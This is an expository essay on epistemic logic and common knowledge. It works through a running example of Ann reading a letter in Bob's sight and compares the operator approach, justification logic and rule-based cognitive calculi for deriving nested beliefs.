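# Deriving beliefs about other agents' beliefs from common knowledge

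## Knowledge, belief and common knowledge in formal logic

Epistemic logic studies reasoning about knowledge and belief. Logicians add operators meaning "Ann knows that …" and "Ann believes that …" to ordinary propositional logic ("not", "and", "if … then") and ask which inferences with these operators are sound. The operators can stand inside one another, so the same notation covers nested beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes or knows. Such beliefs matter in a car sale, for example, where the seller has to consider what the buyer knows about the car's value, and the buyer has to consider what the seller knows about the buyer's knowledge.

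People often infer what others believe about each other from facts that are plain to everyone involved. Suppose Ann reads a letter while Bob watches from across the room. Both can see that Bob has not read it, and each can see that the other sees this. Almost anyone would conclude that Ann believes Bob does not know what the letter says. This conclusion is harder to justify because it is about Ann's beliefs, while the facts plain to both are about Bob and the letter. Logicians have proposed quite different ways to derive it from these facts.

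The modern subject began with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in the early 1950s and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi remark in *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), that philosophers of that period mostly considered one agent at a time. Early work on groups came from outside epistemic logic. David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that a convention, such as stopping at a red light, must be common knowledge among those who follow it, though he based his account of common knowledge on reasons to believe rather than on operators. The sociologist Morris Friedell published a mathematical analysis in the same year, and Robert Aumann introduced the notion to economics in 1976 with a set-theoretic definition. Computer scientists then needed a way to reason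 about what one processor in a network knows about another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), common knowledge was first treated within epistemic logic in two 1984 papers, one by Lehmann and one by Halpern and Moses.

### Operators and possible worlds

The formula K_a φ means "agent a knows that φ", and B_a φ means "agent a believes that φ", where φ stands for any sentence, simple or complex. Here a is Ann, b is Bob, and p is what the letter says. Versions of the letter story appear throughout the literature. In *Epistemic Learning Programs* (2013), the letter either invites its reader to an evening out in Amsterdam or obliges her to give a lecture. We use that version, so p means that Ann has an invitation, and ¬p ("not p") means that she has a lecture to give. We assume that p is true.

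Hintikka explained knowledge by what it rules out. A possible world is one complete way things might be, and Ann knows that φ if φ holds in every world compatible with her information. A model therefore has three ingredients: a set of worlds, a specification of which simple sentences are true at each, and for each agent an accessibility relation, which links a world to all the worlds that the agent cannot rule out there. The rule for the operator is then:

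K_a φ is true at world w exactly if φ is true at every world accessible to a from w.

Since φ may itself contain K or B, the rule also settles the truth of nested sentences.

Two worlds suffice for the letter: w, where p is true, and v, where p is false. The actual world is w. Before Ann opens the envelope neither she nor Bob can tell w from v, so both worlds are accessible to both of them. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi (2026), in *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, start from the same two worlds, but their Bob cannot tell whether Anne opens the letter at all, and that further uncertainty leaves them with four worlds. If Ann reads in plain view, the change is simpler. Her link between w and v disappears and Bob's stays. At w the following sentences are now true:

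- K_a p. The only world accessible to Ann is w, and p holds there.
- ¬K_b p and ¬K_b ¬p. Bob has access to a world of each kind, so he does not know whether p.
- K_b (K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p), with ∨ for "or". Bob knows that Ann knows whether p, since at w she knows p and at v she knows ¬p.
- K_a ¬K_b p. At w, the one world Ann cannot rule out, Bob does not know p.

The last line is true only because whoever drew the model left Bob's link in place and drew no world in which Bob has found out what the letter says. The model makes the assumption of Bob's ignorance precise but doesn't justify it, so the last line doesn't by itself answer the question about Ann.

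Belief follows the same rule but uses a second accessibility relation, which links a world to the worlds compatible with what the agent believes there. Unlike with knowledge, the actual world need not be among them, so an agent's beliefs can be false, including beliefs about what someone else doesn't know. *Arrow Update Synthesis* (2018) contains a case close to the present one, in which Anne learns privately that p, Bill notices nothing, and Bill then incorrectly believes that Anne is uncertain about p.

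### Principles for knowledge and belief

Restrictions on the accessibility relations correspond to general principles. Two packages of principles have become standard, S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. (The names are historical, and the letters and digits in KD45 simply list its axioms.)

| Principle | In words | Knowledge (S5) | Belief (KD45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, distribution | An agent who knows (believes) an implication and its "if" part also knows (believes) its "then" part | K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ) | B_a(φ → ψ) → (B_a φ → B_a ψ) |
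| T, truth axiom | What an agent knows is true | K_a φ → φ | not assumed |
| D, consistency | No agent holds both a sentence and its negation | follows from T | B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ |
| 4, positive introspection | Agents know what they know, and believe that they believe what they believe | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | B_a φ → B_a B_a φ |
| 5, negative introspection | Agents know what they do not know, and believe that they do not believe what they do not believe | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ |

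The S5 principles hold exactly when accessibility is an equivalence relation, meaning that every world is accessible from itself, access runs in both directions, and any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one. This fits the idea that worlds are linked when the agent has the same information in both. For belief, the requirement that every world be accessible from itself is replaced by the weaker one that each world have access to at least one world, so that the agent's beliefs can at least all be true together.

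Philosophers have objected to parts of both packages, especially negative introspection for knowledge, which Hintikka rejected. *Epistemic Logic*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic*, gives a counterexample that also works for the letter. Suppose a prankster has convinced Bob that the letter is about the lecture. It is not, so Bob does not know ¬p. But he thinks he does, so he does not know that he lacks this knowledge. No similar case counts against negative introspection for belief, because Bob is mistaken about the letter, not about what he believes. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, grant that all these axioms are idealisations but defend S5 as a useful one for many applications in distributed computing and economics. That seems fair, because S5 describes agents whose only limitation is missing information,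 and Bob, who can see Ann but not the page, is roughly such an agent.

Both packages also contain a rule of inference, necessitation:

If φ is a theorem, then K_a φ is a theorem too, and likewise B_a φ.

A theorem is a sentence that follows from the axioms alone, without premises about the case at hand. "p or not p" is a theorem, so by necessitation Ann knows that p or not p. Applying the rule again shows that Bob believes that Ann knows it, and further applications yield nested beliefs of any depth, but all of them are beliefs about logic. "Bob has not seen the letter" may be true, but no axiom implies it, so necessitation does not let us put "Ann knows that" in front of it. If we could do so for every true premise, everybody would know every truth. Ann's beliefs about Bob in particular must therefore come from somewhere else, and common knowledge is the obvious candidate.

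Necessitation and axiom K together imply logical omniscience, meaning that agents know every theorem and every consequence of what they know. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that anyone who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar would then know which day of the week 26 July 5018 falls on. One remedy is to read the operator K as implicit knowledge, which includes everything that follows from the agent's information, whether or not the agent has noticed it. K_a φ can then be true even if Ann has never had the thought φ.

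### Shared knowledge, common knowledge and common belief

A group has shared knowledge of p if each member knows p. For Ann and Bob, E p abbreviates K_a p ∧ K_b p, where ∧ means "and". Both can know p without either knowing that the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), which calls this "mutual knowledge", gives the example of a class in which every student has learnt that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else has heard.

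A three-world model, also from the encyclopedia's entry on epistemic logic, shows the gap precisely. To apply it to the letter example, we temporarily change the story so that the sender has told Bob what the letter says and Ann has read it while Bob was not looking.

- At w1, the actual world, p is true and Ann has read the letter.
- At w2, p is true and Ann has not read it.
- At w3, p is false and Ann has not read it.

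Bob cannot tell w1 from w2, since he does not know whether Ann has opened the envelope. Ann cannot tell w2 from w3, since she has not read the letter in either. Each world is also linked to itself, and there are no other links. At w1 Ann knows p, and so does Bob, because p is true at both worlds he considers possible. So E p holds. But at w2, which Bob considers possible, Ann does not know p, because she considers w3 possible. So at w1 Bob does not know that Ann knows p (¬K_b K_a p), even though both of them know what the letter says. Although p is true at both w1 and w2, they must be separate worlds because they differ in what Ann knows.

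Adding one more level of knowledge still leaves the next level missing. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example in which Ann e-mails Bob the date of a dinner. Once Bob has read the message, he knows that she knows the date, but she does not know that he knows this. He replies, and when she reads the reply, she knows that he knows that she knows. But Bob cannot assume that she has read it, so he does not know that she has this knowledge.

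Let E¹p be E p, let E²p be E E p ("everyone knows that everyone knows p"), and so on. Then p is common knowledge, written C p, exactly if Eᵏp is true for every k = 1, 2, 3, …. Because a formula has finite length, this series can't be written as a single conjunction, so logicians add C to the language as an operator with its own axioms, the best known being the fixed-point axiom. *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of the textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, proves that an easier test is equivalent in models. C p is true at a world exactly if p is true at every world reachable from it in one or more steps, where each step follows the accessibility relation of any member of the group. In the three-world model, Bob's link leads from w1 to w2 and Ann's from w2 to w3, where p is false, so p is not common knowledge at w1. In the two-world model of the original story, ¬K_b p is common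 knowledge because the model was drawn so that ¬K_b p is true at both worlds.

Common belief is the same endless series with B in place of K: everyone believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on. The reachability test still applies, since its proof makes no assumption about the accessibility relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines C so that the starting world always counts as reachable. This makes no difference for knowledge, because every world is already accessible from itself, but it would make every common belief true. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues count only worlds reached by a chain of at least one step, so under their definition a common belief can be false. For example, if a student announces to the class that the instructor will be late, and everyone openly believes her, the class has a common belief even if the instructor arrives on time.

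### Where the negation stands

Three formulas about Ann and Bob look much alike and mean different things.

- B_a ¬K_b p: "Ann believes that Bob does not know that she has an invitation." She has a definite opinion about Bob, namely that he lacks a piece of knowledge.
- ¬B_a K_b p: "Ann does not believe that Bob knows that she has an invitation." This is also true if she has no settled opinion, for instance because she wonders whether he caught sight of the page over her shoulder.
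- B_a K_b ¬p: "Ann believes Bob knows that she has no invitation." For this to be true Ann would have to be wrong about her own letter. She might have glanced at it, taken it for the lecture, and supposed that the sender had told Bob the same.

Given the principles in the table, B_a K_b ¬p implies B_a ¬K_b p, because nobody can know both a sentence and its negation. B_a ¬K_b p in turn implies ¬B_a K_b p, because Ann's beliefs are consistent. Neither implication holds in reverse, and confusing the three formulas often leads to bad arguments.

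In English, saying that someone "does not know that p" normally suggests that p is true, but the formula ¬K_b p can be true when p is false. If the letter were about the lecture, for example, there would be no invitation for Bob to know about, so ¬K_b p would be true. ¬K_b p is also compatible with Bob believing p on a hunch, since a lucky guess is not knowledge.

### The public premises and the target

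One agent's ignorance of a fact does not by itself give another agent a belief about that ignorance. *A Model for Knowledge* has a small model in which agent 1 does not know that it is sunny in San Francisco and agent 2, who does know, cannot tell whether agent 1 knows it too. By contrast, in a card game from the same chapter, two players each hold one of three cards, A, B and C, and the third lies face down. A player who holds A knows that the other player does not know this, because the other player's card, whether B or C, leaves two possibilities for the first player's card. Both players know how the game is set up, while agent 2 in the weather example has no comparable information.

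The letter resembles the card game. Let s stand for "Bob has seen the letter". Two premises are common knowledge between Ann and Bob:

1. Bob has not seen the letter: C ¬s.
2. Whoever has not seen the letter does not know p. Applied to Bob: C (¬s → ¬K_b p).

*Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* gives a similar example. Anne lifts a cup and looks at the coin under it, while Bill watches her but cannot see the coin. All of this is common knowledge between them.

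Both premises are substantive, and either could fail. In the story of the talkative sender, Bob knew p without having seen the letter, so premise 2 was false. *Epistemic Learning Programs* includes a variant in which the onlooker, there called Bert, watches through a hidden camera and learns what the letter says. That makes premise 1 false. An Ann who suspected nothing would go on believing that he did not know p, and would be wrong. For this reason the conclusion of interest has B on the outside and K on the inside:

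B_a ¬K_b p: Ann believes that Bob does not know what the letter says.

Neither premise mentions Ann, except as one of the two people C covers, and neither contains the operator B. A derivation of B_a ¬K_b p must therefore get both the reference to Ann and the operator B from C, or from some further rule or assumption.

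## Common knowledge as an operator with axioms

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses, Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi treat common knowledge as an operator, C, with its own axioms, alongside K_a and K_b. On this view nobody needs a special rule for forming beliefs about other people's beliefs, because "Ann knows that Bob knows p" and every longer sentence of the same kind follow from C p by ordinary modal logic.

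One reason for a common knowledge operator is that ordinary dealings between people seem to require more than shared knowledge. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) argue in *Reasoning About Knowledge* that if Ann asks Bob what he thought of "the movie", he can answer properly only if it is common knowledge between them which film she means. A second, technical reason is that one axiom and one rule, added to the axioms for E and K, capture common knowledge completely.

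### The fixed-point axiom and the induction rule

The fixed-point axiom is:

C p ↔ E(p ∧ C p)

That is, p is common knowledge exactly if everyone knows both p and that p is common knowledge. The name comes from the operation that turns any sentence x into E(p ∧ x). Applying it to C p gives a sentence equivalent to C p. This equivalence would be circular as a definition of C p, but it is fine as an axiom, and we need only its left-to-right half to unpack C p into nested knowledge.

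The axiom does not pin C down, however. Suppose C p were false at every world, whatever p might be. Then E(p ∧ C p) would require everyone to know a falsehood, which the truth axiom excludes, so both sides of the equivalence would be false and the axiom would hold. An operator that is never true therefore satisfies the axiom, and the axiom alone can't prove that anything is common knowledge. For that we need the induction rule:

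From p → E(q ∧ p) infer p → C q.

The reachability test from the previous section shows why the rule is sound. Suppose the premise holds at every world, and p is true at w. Then p and q are both true at every world one step from w. Since p is true at those worlds, the premise applies again, so p and q are also true two steps away, and so on. Therefore q is true at every world reachable from w, which is what C q requires. Marti and Studer explain in *The Proof Theory of Common Knowledge* that the axiom makes C q a fixed point and the rule makes it the greatest one, since any sentence that satisfies the axiom in place of C q must imply C q.

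We can also use the rule to derive the first public premise of the letter example. Let e describe the scene, with Ann reading in plain view and Bob across the room. Suppose that whenever e is true, both know e and both know that Bob has not seen the letter, so that e → E(¬s ∧ e). The rule then gives e → C ¬s. But like necessitation, the rule applies only to theorems. Logic alone does not prove e → E(¬s ∧ e), which depends on the room and on what Ann and Bob can see, so we would have to add it as an axiom.

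Marti and Studer also discuss a version that works with facts of the particular case, replacing the rule with an axiom, E p ∧ C(p → E p) → C p, together with distribution and necessitation for C. Their example is two generals who want to attack together. Suppose it is common knowledge that neither attacks unless both know that they are attacking. Then if they attack, the attack is common knowledge. If it is also common knowledge that they attack only after a messenger has delivered the time, an attack implies common knowledge of the delivery. The derivation takes only a few lines, but it requires the conditional p → E p to be common knowledge already.

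### Deriving nested knowledge and nested belief

Here is the derivation of K_a K_b p from C p, with Ann and Bob as the whole group.

1. C p → E(p ∧ C p) (fixed-point axiom)
2. C p → K_b(p ∧ C p) (line 1 and the definition of E)
3. (p ∧ C p) → p (propositional logic)
4. K_b((p ∧ C p) → p) (necessitation, applied to line 3)
5. K_b(p ∧ C p) → K_b p (line 4 and distribution)
6. C p → K_b p (lines 2 and 5)
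7. (p ∧ C p) → K_b p (line 6)
8. K_a((p ∧ C p) → K_b p) (necessitation, applied to line 7)
9. K_a(p ∧ C p) → K_a K_b p (line 8 and distribution)
10. C p → K_a(p ∧ C p) (line 1 and the definition of E)
11. C p → K_a K_b p (lines 9 and 10)

Each repetition of lines 7 to 11 adds another operator. The derivation uses neither the truth axiom nor introspection, so it also works for common belief if we replace K with B throughout. It doesn't use the induction rule either.

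These lines use C p only as the "if" part of an implication, because assuming C p and reasoning from there, though quicker, is risky in modal logic. *Completeness and Complexity*, the third chapter of the textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, explains why. In propositional logic, if ψ follows from the assumption φ, then φ → ψ is a theorem. This fails with necessitation, which takes us from the assumption φ to K_a φ, although φ → K_a φ is not a theorem. A weaker principle does hold, and the chapter sets it as an exercise: if ψ follows from φ, even with necessitation applied to φ, then C φ → C ψ is a theorem. I think this is the neatest statement of what common knowledge contributes, since it lets the group treat a public fact like a law of logic.

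To move from knowledge to belief we add the axiom K_a φ → B_a φ, and the same for Bob: people believe what they know. In terms of models, every world compatible with an agent's beliefs must also be compatible with the agent's knowledge. The derivation continues:

12. K_b p → B_b p (new axiom, for Bob)
13. K_a(K_b p → B_b p) (necessitation, applied to line 12)
14. K_a K_b p → K_a B_b p (line 13 and distribution)
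15. K_a B_b p → B_a B_b p (new axiom, for Ann)
16. C p → B_a B_b p (lines 11, 14 and 15)

The derivation uses necessitation at lines 4, 8 and 13. Line 13 relies on a substantive assumption, because Ann has to know that Bob believes what he knows, and it isn't enough for this to be true. She knows it only because we made the principle an axiom. Combining this axiom with S5, KD45 and one further plausible principle makes belief equivalent to knowledge, even though the axiom seems harmless.

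### The letter

Line 6 holds for any sentence in place of p, and for Ann as well as Bob, so we can apply it to each of the two public premises.

1. C ¬s (premise: Bob has not seen the letter)
2. C(¬s → ¬K_b p) (premise: if he has not seen it, he does not know p)
3. K_a ¬s (line 1 and the theorem C φ → K_a φ)
4. K_a(¬s → ¬K_b p) (line 2 and the same theorem)
5. K_a ¬K_b p (lines 3 and 4, distribution)
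6. B_a ¬K_b p (line 5 and the axiom K_a φ → B_a φ)

This derivation applies necessitation only to a propositional truth, inside the proof of C φ → K_a φ, and never to a premise. On the operator view, the two missing ingredients are Ann, who enters because she belongs to the group that C covers, and B, which enters through the axiom linking knowledge to belief. If we started from common belief instead, we would not need that axiom.

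The negation was already in the second premise, and distribution only moved ¬K_b p under Ann's operator. *Completeness and Complexity* uses distribution in the same form, in an example where agent 1 knows p ∧ q, knows that this implies ¬K_2 r, and therefore knows ¬K_2 r.

We can't drop the second premise and rely on C ¬s alone, as a model with a single world shows. Let p be true and s false in that world, and let the world be accessible to both agents for knowledge and for belief. Then C ¬s is true, but Bob knows p and Ann believes that he does. More generally, everyone in a one-world model knows every truth, so premises that can all hold in such a model never imply that somebody is ignorant of a truth. Adding public facts about who has read what doesn't help unless at least one of them rules out that kind of model. In the letter example, the second premise does so, given that p is true,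 but the axioms for C don't explain how Ann and Bob acquired that premise.

The induction rule lets us derive more than Ann's belief. Let φ be the conjunction of the two premises. Each conjunct implies that everyone knows it and knows that it is common knowledge, so φ → E(¬K_b p ∧ φ) is a theorem. The rule then gives φ → C ¬K_b p, which means that Bob's ignorance is common knowledge if the premises hold. Bob therefore knows that Ann believes he doesn't know what the letter says, Ann knows that he knows this, and so on.

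### Completeness and the cost of deciding validity

An axiom system is sound if it proves only sentences that are true at every world of every model in the intended class, and complete if it proves all of them. *Completeness and Complexity* proves both properties for five systems with common knowledge, including S5 and KD45. The result is surprising, as the chapter itself notes, because C abbreviates an infinite conjunction and the axioms are finite in number. It suggests that the fixed-point description of common knowledge is somehow more basic than the endless series. For our question, it means that a purely modal derivation that fails in one of these systems fails because some model refutes it, and not because we forgot an axiom. (The theorem treats knowledge and belief separately. A system that mixes K and B needs a completeness proof of its own.)

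The proof builds a finite model out of pieces of the sentence being tested. If a sentence of length n is true in some model, it is true in one with at most 2ⁿ worlds. We could therefore decide whether a sentence is valid by checking every model up to that size. This is infeasible in practice, but it shows that a decision procedure exists. The following results show how much one can improve on it for S5 and KD45.

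| Language | Validity is complete for | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, without C | co-NP | An invalid sentence has a counterexample that a computer can check in polynomial time |
| Two or more agents, without C | PSPACE | The problem needs memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the sentence |
| Two or more agents, with C | EXPTIME | The problem can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the sentence |

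A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. With one agent, an invalid sentence fails in a model with no more worlds than the sentence has symbols, so the counterexample is easy to check. With nested knowledge of several agents, some invalid sentences have no such easily checked counterexample, unless NP and PSPACE are the same class. Once common knowledge is added, no program can decide validity in polynomial time for all sentences with C, because polynomial time is provably smaller than EXPTIME. This limit applies to the worst case, and individual proofs can still be short, like the six-line proof for the letter.

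Halpern and Shore (2018), in *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents*, extend the completeness results to infinite groups, where E can no longer abbreviate a finite conjunction of K's. Their decision procedure still runs in time exponential in the length of the formula, counting "common knowledge in group G" as three symbols however many members G has. The procedure needs a way to answer certain questions about group membership, such as whether anyone belongs to one group but not another.

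### Cut elimination and proof search

A more practical complaint is that modus ponens makes proofs hard to find. To reach ψ this way, we need some φ such that φ and φ → ψ are both theorems, but we can't tell from ψ which φ to try. Logicians who care about proof search therefore prefer sequent calculi, which confine this kind of step to a single rule called cut. In many logics, every theorem has a proof without cut. Such a proof typically contains only parts of the sentence it proves, so a computer can work backwards from that sentence.

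Alberucci and Jäger (2005), in *About cut elimination for logics of common knowledge*, showed that this fails for the natural sequent calculus with an induction rule. Their counterexample, which belongs to the basic system without the truth axiom, is equivalent to:

(K_a(p ∧ C q) ∧ K_b(q ∧ C p)) → C(p ∨ q)

The sentence is valid. At any world Ann considers possible, p is true and q is true at every world reachable from there; at any world Bob considers possible, the roles of p and q are reversed. To prove the sentence by induction, we need a condition that still holds after each step from world to world. The "if" part doesn't, because after a step along Ann's relation we are left only with p ∧ C q. The disjunction of the "if" part, C p, and C q does. This disjunction is not part of the sentence being proved, so whoever writes the proof has to think of it and introduce it by a cut.

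Alberucci and Jäger could restrict the cuts to a finite set of sentences built from the goal, but they judged the set far too large for efficient search. They could also remove cuts entirely by replacing induction with a rule for inferring C p from the infinitely many premises E p, E E p, E E E p and so on, but proofs may then be infinite.

How much does this matter for nested beliefs? Less than one might expect. Alberucci and Jäger also proved that when C occurs only on the premise side, a valid sentence has a finite cut-free proof. C p → K_a K_b p is such a sentence, and in their calculus it takes five lines, where each line is a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold:

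1. p, ¬p (axiom)
2. K_b p, ¬K_a p, ¬K_b p (rule for K_b)
3. K_b p, ¬E p (definition of E)
4. K_b p, ¬C p (rule for ¬C)
5. K_a K_b p, ¬C p (rule for K_a)

The step to K_a ¬K_b p in the letter example also has C only in its premises. Difficulties arise when C appears in the conclusion, as in C ¬K_b p.

Later work has largely answered the complaint for those cases too. Marti and Studer describe a calculus in which the infinite rule needs only finitely many premises, because the bound on the size of models limits how many levels of E must be checked. In another, proofs branch finitely but may have infinite branches, provided that each infinite branch keeps unfolding the same occurrence of C. They still saw no calculus that was finite, cut-free and pleasant to work with. They suggested this may be because the logic of common knowledge lacks the interpolation property, which logics with such a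 calculus often have. A logic has this property if, whenever φ → ψ is valid, there is a sentence χ in the vocabulary common to φ and ψ such that φ → χ and χ → ψ are both valid.

For S5, Poggiolesi and Hill (2015) give a finite calculus with a step-by-step procedure for removing cuts. One of its rules can still bring in material from outside the goal, but they show how to restrict it enough for proof search. Zenger (2026), in *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge*, uses cyclic proofs, which are finite trees whose branches may loop back to an earlier line. These loops replace the induction rule. The cyclic calculi need no unrestricted cuts, and Zenger shows how to automate proof search and complete it in exponential time. They are calculi for intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "p or not p", but Zenger also translates the ordinary S5 logic of common knowledge into the intuitionistic one.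 Proofs about common knowledge can therefore be automated, though the calculi are still less tidy than the cut-free calculi of simpler modal logics.

### Justified common knowledge

In 2006, Sergei Artemov proposed avoiding the difficulty by using a different operator. He started from justification logic, which replaces "φ is known" with t:φ, "φ is justified by reason t" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Justification Logic*). If every agent accepts the reasons in question, then t:φ → K_a φ holds for each agent a. According to *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (2019), Artemov then replaces the individual reasons with a single operator J, so that J φ means roughly that some publicly accepted reason supports φ.

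J satisfies J p → E(p ∧ J p), just as C does, but it has no induction rule, so ordinary modal proof methods, including automated search, apply to it. The derivation of K_a K_b p did not use induction, so it also works with J in place of C. In the letter example, we can likewise derive K_a ¬K_b p from J ¬s and J(¬s → ¬K_b p), and then Ann's belief. In a language with both operators, we can use the induction rule for C to prove that J p implies C p. The converse can fail, because p may be common knowledge without a reason of the required kind.

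Without induction, we can prove less. In the scene where e → E(¬s ∧ e) holds, induction let us conclude that it is common knowledge that Bob hasn't seen the letter, but we can't derive J ¬s in a similar way. We have to assume J ¬s and justify it with a reason that both of them accept, such as what each can see across the room. *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge* (2010) keeps induction and supplies explicit reasons for common knowledge in the usual sense. Marti and Studer list as an open problem whether every theorem about C can be rewritten with such reasons in place of the operator.

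## Explicit rules for introducing beliefs

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu also use no induction rule for common knowledge, but they depart further from the operator view than Artemov did. Their systems define "knows", "believes" and "it is common knowledge that" by a list of inference rules rather than by possible worlds. Several of these are belief-introduction rules, whose conclusion is that an agent believes something. With them, one can derive Ann's belief about Bob and cite a rule for every line.

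### Meaning without possible worlds

Logicians usually specify a logic by a formal language, a set of inference rules, and a semantics that defines when sentences are true. *Cognitive Calculi*, a web page by Bringsjord's RAIR Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, explains how to turn such a logic into a cognitive calculus. This involves adding operators for mental verbs such as knowing, perceiving and communicating, adding a way to write "φ is provable from Γ" inside the rules, and then removing the semantics. Any part of the semantics that seems worth keeping must be rewritten as an inference rule.

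Philosophers call this approach proof-theoretic semantics, and their usual example is "and". We may infer "p and q" from p together with q, and we may infer either part from the whole. On this view, someone who has mastered these inferences fully understands the word. Similarly, the meaning of "Ann believes that" consists in when we may ascribe a belief to her and what we may infer once we have.

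The reasons for preferring explicit rules to possible worlds are largely practical. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalises an ethical principle about actions that have both good and harmful effects, which requires operators for perception, desire, intention and obligation as well as for knowledge and belief. In its framework, a new operator needs suitable rules but no accessibility relation. *Metareasoning for Multi-agent Epistemic Logics* (Arkoudas and Bringsjord, 2004) gives a different reason. A theorem prover can work with modal logic translated into first-order logic by quantifying over worlds, but the resulting proofs are about worlds and accessibility, and are hard to turn into reasoning about what people know.

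Without models, however, we can't construct a counterexample to show that a conclusion doesn't follow. We also lose an independent standard for judging the rules, since a bad rule becomes part of what "knows" means.

### The rules

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system is the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). "Deontic" refers to its operator for obligation, which the letter example doesn't need. The event calculus is an existing first-order theory of how events change the world. Each mental operator includes a time, so K(a,t,φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t. P stands for perception, and S(a,b,t,φ) means that a tells b that φ at time t.

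| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R_K | From K(a,t₁,Γ), Γ ⊢ φ and t₁ ≤ t₂, infer K(a,t₂,φ) | Agents know what is provable from what they know |
| R_B | From B(a,t₁,Γ), Γ ⊢ φ and t₁ ≤ t₂, infer B(a,t₂,φ) | Agents believe what is provable from what they believe |
| R1 | C(t, P(a,t,φ) → K(a,t,φ)) | It is common knowledge that perception gives knowledge |
| R2 | C(t, K(a,t,φ) → B(a,t,φ)) | It is common knowledge that knowledge gives belief |
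| R3 | From C(t,φ), t ≤ t₁, …, t ≤ tₙ, infer K(a₁,t₁, … K(aₙ,tₙ,φ) … ) | Common knowledge unfolds into nested knowledge of any depth |
| R4 | From K(a,t,φ), infer φ | What an agent knows is true |
| R12 | From S(a,b,t,φ), infer B(b,t,B(a,t,φ)) | Someone who is told φ believes that the speaker believes φ |

In R_K and R_B, Γ is a set of sentences, and Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is provable from Γ by the rules of the calculus. R_K gives distribution when Γ contains an implication and its "if" part, and necessitation when Γ is empty, because φ is then a theorem.

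R_K and R_B also make agents logically omniscient, so agents remain idealised in this way even without possible worlds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that ordinary people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. They defend the rules as a model of more deliberate agents, such as organisations and strategic actors, and mention dialects of the calculus that limit how deeply operators can be nested. They repeat this defence in *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), a paper about agents that learn by reasoning from very little input.

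Bob knows that Ann is looking at her letter, and therefore that she perceives either that she has an invitation or that she doesn't. By R1 and R_K, he then knows that she knows whether she has one. R1 and R4 together imply that whatever an agent perceives is true, so P can't describe a case in which Ann misreads her letter.

R12 is more cautious. If Ann tells Bob that she has an invitation, the rule gives Bob a belief about what Ann believes, but no belief about the invitation itself. Two people who contradict each other therefore do not give Bob contradictory beliefs about the invitation. But under this rule Bob always takes the speaker to be sincere, even if he has good reason to think she is lying.

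### Two derivations, rule by rule

Here is how to derive "Ann believes that Bob believes p" from common knowledge of p.

1. C(t,p) (premise)
2. K(a,t,K(b,t,p)) (R3, line 1)
3. C(t, K(b,t,p) → B(b,t,p)) (R2, for Bob)
4. K(a,t, K(b,t,p) → B(b,t,p)) (R3, line 3)
5. K(a,t,B(b,t,p)) (R_K, lines 2 and 4)
6. C(t, K(a,t,B(b,t,p)) → B(a,t,B(b,t,p))) (R2, for Ann)
7. K(a,t, K(a,t,B(b,t,p)) → B(a,t,B(b,t,p))) (R3, line 6)
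8. K(a,t,B(b,t,p)) → B(a,t,B(b,t,p)) (R4, line 7)
9. B(a,t,B(b,t,p)) (modus ponens, lines 5 and 8)

In the operator version of this derivation, necessitation gave Ann the knowledge that Bob believes what he knows. Here line 4 does so, and we can write it because R2 is common knowledge and not merely true. Lines 6 to 8 only remove the C from R2 so that we can apply it to Ann. Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2017) use derived rules for such routine steps in *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems*, including one that goes directly from common knowledge to belief.

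For the letter, let t be the moment at which Ann reads it, and let s mean "Bob has seen the letter by t".

1. C(t,¬s) (premise)
2. C(t, ¬s → ¬K(b,t,p)) (premise)
3. K(a,t,¬s) (R3, line 1)
4. K(a,t, ¬s → ¬K(b,t,p)) (R3, line 2)
5. K(a,t,¬K(b,t,p)) (R_K, lines 3 and 4)
6. C(t, K(a,t,¬K(b,t,p)) → B(a,t,¬K(b,t,p))) (R2, for Ann)
7. K(a,t, K(a,t,¬K(b,t,p)) → B(a,t,¬K(b,t,p))) (R3, line 6)
8. K(a,t,¬K(b,t,p)) → B(a,t,¬K(b,t,p)) (R4, line 7)
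9. B(a,t,¬K(b,t,p)) (modus ponens, lines 5 and 8)

R2 introduces the operator B, and R3 brings in Ann. The negation in front of K(b,t,p) comes from the premise on line 2, and the rules can't derive B(a,t,¬K(b,t,p)) from C(t,¬s) alone. The previous section used a single-world model to show this for the operator view. DCEC has no models, so here we argue about the proofs themselves. If we take any proof that uses the rules in the table and ordinary logic, and erase all the operators, including those for perceiving and telling, then K(b,t,p), C(t,p) and B(a,t,K(b,t,p)) all become p. Every step remains valid in ordinary logic. R2, for example, becomes φ → φ, and R12 becomes the inference from φ to φ. The conclusion B(a,t,¬K(b,t,p)) becomes ¬p, so premises that are compatible with p after the erasure can't prove that Ann believes Bob doesn't know p. C(t,¬s) becomes ¬s, which is compatible with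 p. The premise on line 2 becomes ¬s → ¬p, which together with ¬s is incompatible with p.

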